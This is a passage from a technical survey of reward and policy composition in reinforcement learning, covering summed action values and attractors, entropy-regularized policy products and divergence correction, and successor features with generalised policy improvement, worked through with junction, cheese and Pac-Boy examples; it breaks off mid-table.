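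The example resembles Buridan's ass, the donkey that starves because it can't choose between food and water. A coin flip would save the donkey by breaking the tie, but the agent has no tie to break. With rewards of 10 and 9 and γ = 0.9, the scores for staying add up to 17.1, while those for taking the better reward add up to 10, so the agent prefers to stay.

Laroche and colleagues call a state an attractor if its highest summed action value is less than γ times the sum of the state's separate optimal values. That product is the score for staying put, whether or not the agent can stay. In the junction, S is an attractor because the passage scores 16.2 and staying would score 0.9 × 20 = 18. The agent can't stay at S, so it takes the passage and comes straight back.

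Two of their theorems give conditions under which attractors cannot occur. The first requires every learner to be "progressive", meaning that no action is worse for its goal than losing a turn:

Q_j(s, a) ≥ γ · max_a′ Q_j(s, a′) for every state s and action a.

Summing this over the learners contradicts the definition of an attractor. The condition holds in some scheduling problems, where working on one job only delays the others. It fails in the junction, because leaving by Y removes any chance of a reward for goal A. It also fails in most navigation, because a step towards one target is often a step away from another. Even where the condition holds, the agent may behave suboptimally.

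The second theorem covers tasks in which actions have certain results, the agent can undo any action with another, and rewards are never negative. With n actions, no state is an attractor if γ ≤ 1/(n − 1). If the learners are grouped by their favourite action, one group has the largest total of optimal values, G, and the other groups have a combined total of R. After taking the first group's favourite action, the agent can undo it, which delays the other groups' rewards by two turns, so that action scores at least G + γ²R. Staying would score γG + γR. The first score is at least as large whenever G ≥ γR, which holds when γ ≤ 1/(n − 1) because none of the n − 1 other groups has a total above G.

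With four directions of movement, that means a γ of at most ⅓, which is far below the usual settings. Laroche and colleagues show what can happen above it. An agent has a fruit one step to the north, one to the east and one to the west, with a wall to the south. Eating a fruit gives a reward of 1 but takes the agent a step further from the other two, so the sum for eating is 1 + 2γ². Bumping into the wall leaves all three fruits one step away, for a sum of 3γ. For any γ between ½ and 1, bumping into the wall has the higher sum. When γ is 0.9, the sums are 2.70 for the wall and 2.62 for eating, so the agent never eats, although it could have had all three fruits in five steps.

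A lower discount factor can correct the behaviour without changing the design. Learners that plan with γ = 0.7 choose correctly in both versions of the junction, even if the real discount factor is still 0.9. But at 0.6 they undervalue the passage and miss its return of 14.4 when Z yields 8. The right setting depends on the task, and a low γ gives distant rewards almost no weight.

### Three assumptions about the future

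Laroche and colleagues call the learners advisors and classify them by the policy each one evaluates. An egocentric advisor evaluates its own best policy, as in the junction table. An agnostic advisor evaluates a policy that chooses every action with equal probability. An empathic advisor evaluates the policy the arbitrator is following, an idea Laroche and colleagues took from earlier work with Sarsa.

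Agnostic and empathic values both add up exactly, because in each case all the advisors evaluate the same policy. Neither method can therefore produce an attractor of the kind above. Applied to the junction, with a third version in which Z pays 6, the three methods give these results:

| Advisors | Z pays 8 | Z pays 6 | Z pays 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egocentric | loop, 0 | loop, 0 | loop, 0 |
| Agnostic | passage and Z, 14.4 | X or Y, 10 | X or Y, 10 |
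| Empathic | passage and Z, 14.4 | passage and Z, 10.8 | X or Y, 10 |

The agnostic agent chooses the wrong action when the reward at Z is 6. Its advisors assume that an agent at M will return to S half the time, which lowers the score of the passage to 9.4, just below the exits. In general, the agnostic method guarantees only an improvement on random behaviour. It is especially unsuited to dangerous environments, because an agent that assumes its later steps will be random will avoid a bridge that it could cross safely.

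Empathic advisors reach the optimal policy for the summed goal if each sees the full state. But designers often use separate advisors so that each can ignore most of the state. An advisor concerned with one fruit then can't predict what the arbitrator will do about the others, so it has to estimate the next action from what it sees, and the resulting policy may not be optimal.

### Fruit and ghosts

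Laroche and colleagues tested all three methods in Pac-Boy, a simplified Pac-Man. The maze has 76 positions, and each position except the starting one has a fruit with probability ½, so a game starts with 37.5 fruits on average. Eating a fruit gives a reward of 1, and touching either of two randomly moving ghosts gives −10. A game ends when the last fruit is gone or after 300 steps. The full game has about 10^28 states, but an advisor for one fruit has only 76, one for each position of Pac-Boy, and an advisor for one ghost has 76², or 5,776, one for each pair of Pac-Boy and ghost positions.

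Each agent trained for 50 rounds of 20,000 steps and played 80 test games after each round. A random policy scored around −80.

Egocentric advisors with γ = 0.9 sent Pac-Boy to the middle of the maze, where he stood still until a ghost came close, dodged it perfectly and went on waiting. With γ = 0.4, they were nearly optimal. This value is above the theorem's threshold of ⅓, so attractors can exist, but below the ½ at which Pac-Boy could get stuck against a wall. Agnostic advisors with γ = 0.9 collected most of the fruit but rarely finished a game. Empathic advisors with γ = 0.9 were nearly optimal after only 10 rounds, although they saw only part of the state. They had some trouble with the last few fruits and took about 20 turns longer to finish than the egocentric advisors with γ = 0.4.

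The low discount factor did badly when every advisor's reward included random noise. A fruit ten steps away is worth about 0.39 when γ is 0.9 but only 0.0003 when γ is 0.4, a value so small that even slight noise will hide it. The empathic agent did better than the egocentric one even when the empathic agent's noise had 100 times the variance.

The egocentric sum's one real advantage is that it is easy to learn. In a second experiment, Laroche and colleagues trained neural networks to predict the value of states in a 5 × 5 grid with five fruits, using the correct values for 1,000 states. Some networks learned the true optimal value, which depends on the best of 120 possible orders for collecting the fruits. Others learned the egocentric sum, which depends only on the distance to each fruit. Perfect knowledge of the true value would have produced much better play, but with 1,000 examples,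 the networks that learned the egocentric sum played better. They learned even faster when they predicted each fruit's contribution separately.

The best-known early success of this approach came in 2017, when van Seijen and colleagues used their Hybrid Reward Architecture to master Ms. Pac-Man, then one of the hardest Atari games for learning programs. They divided the game into hundreds of small tasks, trained a learner for each one in parallel, and used agnostic values.

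### Separate values for a shared policy

Most recent systems with separate values avoid the junction's error by having every learner evaluate the same policy. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, 2022) describes such a system for continuous actions, such as the forces on a simulated robot's joints. In eight standard tasks, the system learns a separate action value for each existing part of the reward, such as moving forward or not falling over.

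Mathematically, splitting the reward should not change the best policy, but the first version by MacGlashan and colleagues did clearly worse than an ordinary learner. Like many current methods, it kept two estimates of every action value and used the lower one to avoid overestimating. Taking the lower estimate separately for each part made the total too low. The researchers fixed this by using whichever set of estimates had the lower total, and they also adjusted the training to reduce conflicts between the parts. The final version slightly outperformed the ordinary learner overall.

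Their main purpose was diagnosis. For example, when a simulated walker came close to a pit, for a short time the penalty for falling influenced its movements more than the reward for going forward did. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues similarly use separate values to explain why an agent preferred one action to another.

Roboticists estimate a separate score for each goal and add the scores to make learning easier. *Efficient Real-World Online Reinforcement Learning for Robot Manipulation* (2026) describes a system that estimates one value for grasping an object and another for completing the task, because each is simpler to predict than their total. In *VADAR*, Saxena, Goel and colleagues (2026) do the same for long household tasks with many subgoals. Their robot has a single policy, and each subgoal has a critic, a network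 that estimates how well the policy will do on that subgoal. The policy is trained to maximise a weighted sum of these estimates.

Of the methods they compared, only this one learned reliably on a simulated dishwasher-loading task. In a separate test, Saxena and colleagues froze a policy that imitated demonstrations, had it propose four sequences of movements at a time, and used the critics to choose among them. Success rose from 23% to 55% on a tea-arranging task and from 32% to 77% on hanging up a tool. With a critic trained only on the reward for finishing, the success rates were 23% and 44%.

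With fixed weights, training one critic on the summed subgoal rewards should in theory give the same policy as adding the scores of separate critics, but the single critic failed to learn the harder tasks. Separate critics helped because each had a nearer target to predict, much as in the 5 × 5 grid.

*Regularized Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that existing learners with separate systems for rewards and punishments still train the two largely independently and combine them afterwards. Such designs can run into the problem seen at the junction when the two systems' scores are based on different future actions.

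### One learner for each bodily need

Animals also have several goals at once, such as keeping their water, energy and temperature within limits. *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) tests whether a simulated animal does better with one learner for each need or one for all of them. The animal moved around a grid with four resources, each concentrated in a different corner. Its four internal levels started at 0.5, fell slowly with every step and had a target of 5. In the modular version, four Q-learners each estimated action values, and the animal took the action with the highest sum, which is the egocentric method.

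The modular animal did as well as or better than the best single learner with almost no random actions at the start, whereas the single learner needed a long initial period of them to find good behaviour. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that the modular animal explores anyway, because its most urgent need takes it to places that the learners for its other needs would not have chosen. Halfway through the 30,000 steps, the researchers fixed one level at 20, far outside its normal range. The modular animal kept the other three levels steady, while the single learner lost control of them and did not clearly recover.

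These results do not conflict with the theory of attractors, because both animals used γ = 0.5, the setting at which the single learner did best. At that setting, a reward delayed by ten steps counts for about a thousandth of its size, so disagreements about the distant future hardly matter. The two animals also had slightly different goals, as well as different numbers of learners. Each module's reward depended on the square of its own deviation from the target, while the single learner's depended on the square root of the summed fourth powers of all four deviations. The single learner's formula puts more weight on whichever need is furthest from its target.

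A longer study by the same team, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), found the same advantages in a wider range of environments. The modular agents also coped better as the number of needs increased.

Evidence from brains is more limited. *Reward Bases* (Millidge, Song and colleagues, 2024) proposes that the brain learns a separate value for each type of reward and weights it by the current need, so that hunger immediately raises the value of places with food. This would explain an experiment in which rats learned to associate one lever with sugary juice and another with unpleasantly salty water. When experimenters deprived them of salt for the first time, the rats went straight to the salt lever. A learner that stored only one value per lever would have had to taste the salt again before preferring that lever.

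Millidge and colleagues also looked for signs of separate values in recordings of 19 dopamine neurons from one monkey that saw signals predicting either juice or banana. Seven neurons responded differently to the two rewards, though most seemed to respond to a mixture. The researchers describe the test as preliminary, and they knew of no other suitable published dataset.

Their claim that an agent with such values can instantly obtain the optimal values for any new combination of needs is true only if its behaviour would stay the same. In their demonstration, the agent learned its values while wandering at random, so a weighted sum gives the value of wandering at random under the new needs, as with agnostic advisors. This hardly matters for the rats, because pressing a lever determines the outcome immediately. But a rat that has to plan a route past both food and water could still choose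 badly.

Richman, Ticea and colleagues (2023) tested a version of the Buridan's ass problem in *Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time*. Mice that were both hungry and thirsty could lick one spout for liquid food or another for water, hundreds of times in a session. They took one reward many times in a row and then suddenly switched to the other, without getting stuck between the two. When the two needs were roughly balanced, a mouse repeated its last choice more than 90% of the time.

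The theory would not predict an attractor here. Licking for water postpones the food by one trial, which is no worse than waiting, so learners for hunger and thirst would both be progressive. But the long runs are hard to explain if mice just add up values weighted by their current needs. Such a mouse would drink until hunger became the stronger need, eat until thirst did, and soon alternate regularly. In fact, the previous choice predicted the next one better than hunger and thirst levels did. Richman and colleagues also found that about a fifth of the neurons they recorded carried information about the coming choice before the mouse knew a reward was available, which suggests the brain keeps one goal for a while instead of weighing both again on every trial.

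## Composition when randomness is rewarded

An ordinary optimal policy doesn't show which action is second best. Designers can change this by rewarding the agent for acting partly at random. The agent then has some chance of choosing any action, and a higher chance of choosing better ones.

They do this in two ways. An entropy bonus pays the agent β times the entropy of its policy, −Σ π(a) log π(a), which is highest when all actions are equally likely. A KL penalty charges the agent β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its policy and a reference policy:

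KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_a π(a) log( π(a) / π_ref(a) ).

The divergence is zero when the two policies match and positive otherwise. If the reference policy gives every action the same probability, the two objectives differ only by a constant, so results for the penalty also apply to the bonus.

Researchers first rewarded randomness for reasons other than composition: it keeps a learner trying alternatives and preserves several good solutions instead of one. In *Composable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Haarnoja, Pong and colleagues (2018) used an entropy bonus and trained a robot arm in under two hours to stack Lego blocks. When they pushed the arm into positions far from its usual path, it recovered every time.

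### One decision

Suppose the agent makes a single choice, and action a has the reward r(a). The agent maximises

J(π) = Σ_a π(a) r(a) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

To find the best policy, define

π*(a) = π_ref(a) · e^(r(a)/β) / k, with k = Σ_a π_ref(a) · e^(r(a)/β).

Taking logarithms gives r(a) = β log k + β log( π*(a)/π_ref(a) ). Putting this into J, the reference policy cancels and leaves

J(π) = β log k − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

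The first term does not depend on π, and the second is zero only when π equals π*. So π*, the soft-optimal policy, is the only optimum, and its value is β log k.

Now take the soft-optimal policies for goals A and B, raise them to the powers w and 1 − w, and multiply:

π_A(a)^w · π_B(a)^(1−w) ∝ π_ref(a) · e^( (w·r_A(a) + (1−w)·r_B(a)) / β ).

The right-hand side is the soft-optimal policy for the weighted sum of the two rewards, so the product of the two policies is exactly optimal. Computing it requires only the two policies and the weight, not the reward values.

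The four responses in Shi and colleagues' counterexample show the difference. Here the reference policy is uniform, β is 0.1 and the goals have equal weight.

| Response | Reward for A | Reward for B | π_A | π_B | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | −1 | 0.993 | <0.001 | 0.497 | 0.007 |
| Second | −1 | 1 | <0.001 | 0.993 | 0.497 | 0.007 |
| Compromise | ½ | ½ | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.980 |
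| Fourth | 0 | 0 | <0.001 | <0.001 | <0.001 | 0.007 |

Each base policy picks the compromise with probability 0.007, but the product of the two policies picks it 98% of the time. Averaging the probabilities instead leaves the compromise as rare as before. Multiplying favours the compromise because it penalises any response that either policy makes very unlikely, and each policy gives the other's most likely response a probability far below 0.007.

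### Reaching either goal

Over many steps, action values take the place of rewards. The soft-optimal policy in state s is proportional to π_ref(a|s) · e^(Q(s,a)/β), where

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[ V(s′) ] and V(s) = β log Σ_a π_ref(a|s) · e^(Q(s,a)/β).

V is a "soft maximum" of the action values, close to the highest one when β is small. Multiplying two policies now amounts to averaging their action values. These averages may differ from the action values of the averaged reward, so the product formula is no longer exact in general.

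A different combination does stay exact. In 2009 Emanuel Todorov described a class of tasks, linearly solvable Markov decision processes, which Dvijotham and Todorov (2012), in *A Unifying Framework for Linearly Solvable Control*, later extended. The agent directly chooses the probabilities of the next state. It pays a cost q(s) for being in each state, plus a KL penalty for departing from the passive dynamics p₀, the way the system moves when left alone. With β = 1, write h(s) = e^(V(s)), where V is minus the lowest expected cost from s. Then

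h(s) = e^(−q(s)) · Σ_s′ p₀(s′|s) · h(s′).

This equation contains no maximum and is linear in h, so the sum of two solutions is also a solution. If two goals differ only in their rewards for finishing, and the combined task's h equals the sum of theirs at every finishing state, then it equals that sum at every other state too.

For example, suppose a rat is in a corridor of five cells with a cheese at each end. Left alone, it steps left or right with equal probability. Each step has a penalty q of 0.223, so e^(−q) is 0.8 and h in each inner cell is 0.4 times the sum of h in the two neighbouring cells. For goal A, h is 1 at the left cheese and 0 at the right one, which gives finishing on the right an infinite penalty. For goal B, the two end values are swapped.

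| | Left cheese | Next to it | Middle | Next to right | Right cheese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal A | 1 | 0.494 | 0.235 | 0.094 | 0 |
| Goal B | 0 | 0.094 | 0.235 | 0.494 | 1 |
| Either goal | 1 | 0.588 | 0.471 | 0.588 | 1 |

The last row is the sum of the first two and satisfies the same rule. For example, 0.4 × (1 + 0.471) = 0.588. The rat moves to each neighbouring cell with a probability proportional to p₀ times that cell's h. Beside the left cheese, it steps left with probability 0.81 under goal A, 0 under goal B and 0.68 under the combined goal.

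The 0.68 also comes from mixing the two base policies. *Unifying Entropy Regularization in Optimal Control* (Bhole, Mahmoudi Filabadi and colleagues, 2025) gives the general formula, in which each policy's weight in a state is its share of the total h there. Beside the left cheese, policy A has weight 0.494/0.588, or 0.84, and 0.84 × 0.81 is 0.68. Mixing the policies with equal odds would send the rat left only 40% of the time, even though the cheese is one step away. Choosing randomly between the policies can therefore be optimal, but the odds have to change from cell to cell, and setting them requires the values as well as the policies.

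The result depends on several conditions:

- The goals share the same states, moves, step costs and reference behaviour, and differ only in the rewards for finishing.
- There is no discounting. A discount factor would raise h(s′) to the power γ, and the equation would no longer be linear.
- Moves have certain results, or the agent sets the chances of the next state itself.
- The combined reward for finishing is a soft maximum of the separate ones, β log( w_A·e^(r_A/β) + w_B·e^(r_B/β) ), so one good ending is enough.

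The result no longer holds when the environment itself is random. Suppose finishing at the wrong cheese gives a reward of −10 instead of −∞, and a trapdoor drops the rat beside either cheese with equal probability, ending the task. For a rat that wants either cheese, the trapdoor always succeeds, so its value is 0. For goal A or goal B alone, its value is −5 on average. Adding the exponentials of these two values and taking the log gives log(e⁻⁵ + e⁻⁵), or about −4.3, which is far below the correct value of 0.

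Bhole and colleagues recover the exact result by also letting the agent plan as if the transitions between states were more favourable than they are. They put one KL penalty on the policy and another on the changes to the transitions, and the result is exact when the two penalties have equal weight. The trapdoor is then worth −0.69 for each goal, and the exponentials of these two values add up to 1, which corresponds to the correct value of 0. But this makes the agent risk-seeking, because it values a gamble worth −5 on average at −0.69.

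*Will it Blend?* (Van Niekerk, James and colleagues, 2018) proved the exact result for action values in tasks where each move has a certain outcome, and tested it in a small video game. The agent received only images as input and moved around a grid with six objects, each a square or a circle in one of three colours. Every step gave a reward of −0.1, and picking up a correct object gave a reward of 1 and ended the game. The researchers trained one network to collect purple objects and another to collect blue ones. Without further training, the agent combined their action values and took the shortest path to any purple or blue object. Training a network directly on the combined task was harder, because a large entropy bonus made its behaviour too random and a small one left it pursuing only one of the targets.

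### Averaging over many steps

Haarnoja and colleagues argue that robots more often need to achieve both of two goals than either one, such as moving to a target while avoiding an obstacle. They define the combined goal's reward as the average of the two rewards, and approximate its action values by averaging the base goals' soft action values. As with ordinary values, this average is never too low and is usually too high.

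With soft values, the excess has a simple form. Averaging the action values with weights w and 1 − w and then taking the soft maximum gives

w·V_A(s) + (1−w)·V_B(s) − d(s), where d(s) = −β log Σ_a π_A(a|s)^w · π_B(a|s)^(1−w).

The quantity d(s) measures how much the two policies disagree in state s. It is zero if they are identical and grows as they favour increasingly different actions. With equal weights, it is β/2 times a standard measure called the Rényi divergence of order ½.

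Haarnoja and colleagues use it to bound the error. If Q_avg is the average and Q* the correct action value, then

Q_avg(s, a) ≥ Q*(s, a) ≥ Q_avg(s, a) − C_max(s, a),

where C_max(s, a) = γ · E[ d(s′) + max_a′ C_max(s′, a′) ].

C_max is the largest discounted sum of disagreement that any behaviour could encounter after action a. A second theorem bounds the loss from acting on the averaged values by the sum of C_max along the path the agent then takes.

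At the junction, with a reward of 8 at Z for each goal, γ = 0.9, β = 1 and a uniform reference policy, the policies disagree only at S, where policy A leaves by X 94% of the time and policy B leaves by Y 94% of the time. This makes d(S) 2.64. Going back from M has an averaged action value of 8.07 and a correct value of 5.28, so the error is 2.79. The bound allows an error of 12.49 because it assumes that the agent keeps returning to S, where the policies disagree again each time. Haarnoja and colleagues expected the bound to be quite loose.

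In practice, averaging worked well on the robots tested. In simulation, an arm learned to push a cylinder to a given left-right position and, separately, to a given front-back position. Averaging the action values from the two tasks brought the cylinder to within 0.11, 0.09 and 0.15 units of three target points. Policies trained directly on the combined tasks did about the same, at 0.11, 0.12 and 0.18 units.

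An experiment on a real robot arm combined a Lego-stacking policy with one that avoided an obstacle. Each of the two policies and their combination ran ten times with the obstacle in place. The avoidance policy never stacked the blocks. The stacking policy hit the obstacle every time but still stacked the blocks in three runs. The combined policy avoided the obstacle and stacked the blocks in all ten.

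These goals hardly conflict. A cylinder can have the right left-right position at any front-back position, and the avoidance policy was also rewarded for approaching the target block. Van Niekerk and colleagues tried averaging in their video game, where the goals "blue" and "square" overlap only in the blue square. Averaging gave a good approximation, but the agent behaved suboptimally near beige squares, which satisfy only one of the goals.

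### Correcting the average

Haarnoja and colleagues ended by asking whether a correction could remove the error. Hunt, Barreto and colleagues (2019), in *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction*, found an exact one:

Q*(s, a) = w·Q_A(s, a) + (1−w)·Q_B(s, a) − C(s, a),

C(s, a) = −βγ · E[ log Σ_a′ π_A(a′|s′)^w · π_B(a′|s′)^(1−w) · e^(−C(s′,a′)/β) ].

The first two factors in the sum measure disagreement in the next state, and the third brings in disagreement further ahead. Unlike C_max, this correction allows for the agent steering away from trouble. At the junction with β = 1, it gives:

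| Place and action | Averaged value | Correction | Correct value |
|---|---|---|---|
| S, leave by X or Y | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| S, take the passage | 7.23 | 0.60 | 6.63 |
| M, leave by Z | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| M, go back to S | 8.07 | 2.79 | 5.28 |

The passage needs a correction of 0.60, even though it leads to M, where the two policies are identical. The correction comes entirely from the chance of returning to S later. Going back is slightly better than Z under the averaged values, but Z is clearly better after correction.

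The recursion for C uses the two policies, the weight, β, γ and the way actions lead to states, but no rewards. The soft-optimal policy for the combined goal is proportional to π_A^w · π_B^(1−w) · e^(−C/β), so the same quantities determine it. With a KL penalty, some rule G therefore turns two optimal policies into the optimal policy for the weighted sum of their rewards, which is impossible for ordinary optimal policies. The exception to Shi and colleagues' Theorem 3 extends from one decision to many, provided that the agent knows or can learn how the world responds to its actions.

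But applying this rule takes about as much computation as solving the combined task. The correction needs a value for every state and action, and each value depends on the values of later states and actions, as in ordinary planning. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Adamczyk, Arriojas and colleagues, 2022) proves that such a correction is itself the optimal value function of another task with the same states and actions. In that task, the uncorrected policy serves as the reference policy, and the rewards measure the error of the simple combination.

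Learning the correction may still be easier than learning the combined task directly. In a small maze where reaching either of two walls was enough, Adamczyk and colleagues found that the correction converged much faster than the combined task's own values. An agent can also learn the correction from stored experience. In Hunt and colleagues' version, the agent doesn't need to have recorded the rewards for both goals. However, it has to learn a correction for every weight it may want to use, and estimation becomes harder with more than two goals.

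### Three pairs of grid tasks

Hunt and colleagues compared averaging, their correction, and generalised policy improvement on an 8 × 8 grid where the agent moves diagonally and the task never ends. Generalised policy improvement scores each action by the highest value any old policy would earn on the new goal if followed after that action. The table shows the results when the two goals have equal weight.

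| Pair of goals | Averaged action values | Generalised policy improvement | Corrected values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left and right | poor | good | optimal |
| Left and up | good | misses chances to satisfy both | optimal |
| "Tricky" | poor | poor | optimal |

In the left-right task, the agent can satisfy only one goal at a time, so the best behaviour resembles one of the base policies. An agent following the averaged values does not commit to either side. In the left-up task, a single direction serves both goals, and the agent following the averaged values takes it even from the far corner.

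In the tricky pair, each goal has a reward of 1 in a different cell of the bottom-left corner, and the top-right corner gives a reward of 0.75 for both goals at once. Both base policies head for the bottom left. They agree for most of the way and differ only on arrival, so averaging them reveals no conflict until the agent is already there. The correction accounts for this future disagreement from the start and sends the agent to the top right.

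Hunt and colleagues plot the shortfalls on a logarithmic scale without listing them, but the rewards give a rough idea of their size. With equal weights, a cell that gives a reward of 1 for a single goal is worth 0.5 per step, and a shared cell is worth 0.75. An agent that settles in the wrong corner therefore collects at least a third less reward per step than it would in the shared cell.

The same pattern appeared with simulated bodies, including a jointed arm, a jumping ball and a four-legged "ant". Averaging did badly on tricky tasks, while the correction did well on all tasks. When the ant had two targets it could not reach at the same time, the averaged values often left it between them, like the rat that averages its steps.

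Hunt and colleagues also trained a network on the same experience to learn the combined task's values directly for every weight. It matched the correction on some bodies but did not learn a good policy for the ant. A simpler version of the correction, learned only for equal weights and rescaled by 4w(1−w) for other weights, did almost as well as the full one except on the simplest body, a sliding point. The amount of learning the correction requires therefore varies, even if in principle it is comparable to learning the combined task anew.

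### Bounds for other combinations

Even without a correction, an agent can know whether its estimates are too high or too low. Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2023), in *Bounding the Optimal Value Function in Compositional Reinforcement Learning*, extend the bounds to many ways of combining rewards, in stochastic environments and with rewards at any step. If the new reward at each step is the higher of two old ones, the optimal action value is at least the higher of the two old action values. If the new reward is the lower of the two, the optimal action value is at most the lower old value. If it is a weighted average, the optimal action value is still at most the same weighted average of the old values.

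Taking the lower of the two rewards at each step does not represent the rat's goal of collecting both cheeses. A step onto one cheese earns no reward for the other, so the lower reward is zero everywhere.

Each of these bounds has a counterpart in the opposite direction, but computing it exactly requires solving another task. A simpler bound divides the largest one-step error by 1 − γ. At the junction with no reward for randomness, this bound allows an error of 17.1, although the averaged values never exceed 10 and the largest actual error is 2.52.

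The bounds that need no extra solving can also help an agent that trains on the combined task. In a 6 × 6 maze with rewards along the left side or the bottom, an agent learned faster when Adamczyk and colleagues penalised value estimates that broke the bound. Correcting the estimates only when the agent acted also gave high scores, but left the underlying values wrong. The agent could still score well because either base policy already solved the combined task.

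### When the reward for randomness shrinks

The weight β controls how well averaging works, and the junction shows the trade-off. The table gives the discounted reward for the two goals together, excluding the penalty. The best possible result without any penalty is 14.4.

| β | Averaged action values | Corrected values |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11.2 | 11.7 |
| 1 | 11.4 | 13.0 |
| 0.5 | 9.5 | 14.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 14.4 |

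When β is 2, both agents act so randomly that the correction hardly matters. As β falls, the corrected agent approaches the best route, while the averaging agent goes back to looping between S and M. At β = 0.1, it leaves by Z on only about one visit in 8,000. Randomness hid the error in the averaged values at higher β because it let the agent leave the loop by chance.

Haarnoja and colleagues point out that two different deterministic policies have infinite divergence, and conclude that such policies are poorly suited to composition. But the error in the averaged values stays finite, because β multiplies the divergence and shrinks as the divergence grows. In the limit, d(s) is the average of the two goals' highest action values minus the highest averaged action value, which is 1.9 at S. Composition without randomness can work when the goals are compatible. In a pushing experiment by Haarnoja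 and colleagues, a deterministic learner's averaged values brought the cylinder to within 0.19, 0.12 and 0.09 units of the targets.

For "either" goals, Van Niekerk and colleagues show that the soft maximum of the action values becomes an ordinary maximum as β approaches zero, and that composition remains exact under the same conditions. However, the weights no longer have any effect. At β = 1, their agent collected more beige squares and fewer purple circles as the weight on beige rose, but this gradual adjustment is not possible at β = 0.

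The product of two policies performs worst. In the example with four responses, policy A gives the compromise a probability of 0.007 at β = 0.1 and about 2 × 10⁻²² at β = 0.01. The formula is still exact there, but a learner that estimates probabilities from samples would never sample the compromise, and at β = 0 the compromise has zero probability. Hunt and colleagues had a milder version of this problem. When β was too small, their base policies often found only one solution, and every method of combining them behaved alike. When β was too large, the policies were too random to do well. They had to set β separately for each body, at values from 0.05 to 1.

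## Choosing among old behaviours by their value for the new goal

Adding or averaging action values fails when the separate values rest on incompatible plans for later steps. An agent can avoid this by working out what each old policy, followed as a whole, would earn on the combined goal. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a method they named generalised policy improvement. At every step, the agent does three things:

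1. For each base policy and each available action, it computes the value, on the combined goal, of taking that action once and then following that base policy for good.
2. It takes the action with the highest of all these values.
3. It repeats the calculation in the next state, where a different base policy may come out best.

In symbols, the agent takes the action a with the highest max_i Q^(π_i)(s, a), where every Q uses the rewards of the combined goal.

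Suppose that reaching the big cheese is worth 1 and ends the rat's walk, that each small cheese is worth ½ if the goal includes it, and that rewards shrink by a tenth for each unit walked. On the combined goal, behaviours A and B are each worth 0.92 at the start. Say the rat picks A and walks to the blue cheese. From there, A is worth 0.74 because it leads only to the big cheese, while B is worth 0.82 because it leads to the pink cheese and then the big one. The rat switches to B and eats all three cheeses, so the whole walk is worth 0.98.

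So the method can find the switching point that neither behaviour specifies. But the values must reflect what the rat has eaten. If they depended on position alone, A would still get credit at the blue cheese for a cheese the rat had already eaten. The pink cheese also has to be worth the detour. With these distances, the rat switches only if a small cheese is worth more than 0.39. Below that, it goes straight from the blue cheese to the big one, which is optimal for those rewards because they allow the rat to skip a cheese to save time.

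A strict "both or nothing" reward causes more trouble. If the rat earns 1 for finishing with both small cheeses eaten and 0 otherwise, neither base policy earns anything when followed from the start. Every first step has a value of 0, so the method gives the rat no guidance until it happens to be one step away from a small cheese.

### Successor features

Evaluating every old policy on every new goal could take as long as learning the new goal directly. Barreto and colleagues avoid most of this work by assuming that rewards are weighted sums of known features:

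r = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_dφ_d.

The features φ describe what happens at each step, and the weights w express the goal. For the rat, the features could be eating the blue cheese, eating the pink one and reaching the big one. Goal A then has the weights (½, 0, 1), goal B has (0, ½, 1) and the combined goal has (½, ½, 1).

The successor features of a policy are the discounted totals of each feature that the agent can expect under it:

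ψ^π(s, a) = E[ φ at the first step + γ·(φ at the second) + γ²·(φ at the third) + … ].

The policy's action value for any goal of this kind is the weighted sum of these totals, Q^π(s, a) = w · ψ^π(s, a). At the blue cheese, the successor features are (0, 0, 0.74) for behaviour A and (0, 0.66, 0.49) for behaviour B. If the value of the pink cheese now drops to 0.2, B's value falls to 0.62, below A's 0.74, and the rat can tell at once that it should follow A.

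Successor features obey the same recursion as ordinary values, with features in place of rewards, so any method for learning values can learn them. When every possible move has its own feature, successor features are the discounted visit counts of the occupancy measure, starting from a given state and action. They also work for any number of goals, whereas the correction that Hunt and colleagues derived for averaged action values becomes much harder to estimate with more than two. However, as Hunt and colleagues point out, the agent has to observe all the features while it learns its old policies, so a rat practising goal A would have to keep track of pink cheese too.

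Barreto and colleagues tested the combination in a simulated building with four rooms, where an agent picked up three kinds of object on its way to an exit. The value of each kind changed every 20,000 steps, giving 250 tasks in total. The agent kept learning in each task but started from its old policies. On average, it collected more than twice as much reward as an agent that reused policies by an older method, and that agent collected about twice as much as one using ordinary Q-learning. In a second experiment, a simulated robot arm trained on 4 of 12 target positions also improved on the 8 it had never practised.

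### At least as good as every old policy

Generalised policy improvement never does worse than any of the base policies, from any state. To see why, let Q_max(s, a) be the highest value that action a has under any base policy, and let π be the policy that always takes the action with the highest Q_max. In the next state s′, no base policy is worth more than Q_max(s′, π(s′)), because π has chosen the best combination of action and base policy. Therefore

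Q_max(s, a) ≤ E[ r + γ·Q_max(s′, π(s′)) ].

On the left, the agent takes a and then commits itself to one old policy. On the right, it lets π choose one more action before committing itself, and this costs nothing. Applying the inequality again at s′ puts off the commitment by another step, and so on. After n steps, the part of the value that still depends on an old policy carries a factor of γⁿ, which shrinks towards zero. What remains is the value of following π throughout, so

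Q^π(s, a) ≥ Q_max(s, a).

If the agent's value estimates are wrong by up to ε, the guarantee weakens by 2ε/(1 − γ), which is 20ε when γ is 0.9.

The guarantee rules out the endless loop that adding action values caused at the junction. Both base policies earn 10 there, so generalised policy improvement must earn at least 10.

### Why it misses the passage

At the junction, it earns exactly 10. The table compares its scores with the true values for the summed goal when the compromise exit Z gives a reward of 8 for each goal. The last column repeats the sums of the separate optimal values.

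| Place and action | Highest value under an old policy | True value | Sum of separate values |
|---|---|---|---|
| S, leave by X or Y | 10 | 10 | 10 |
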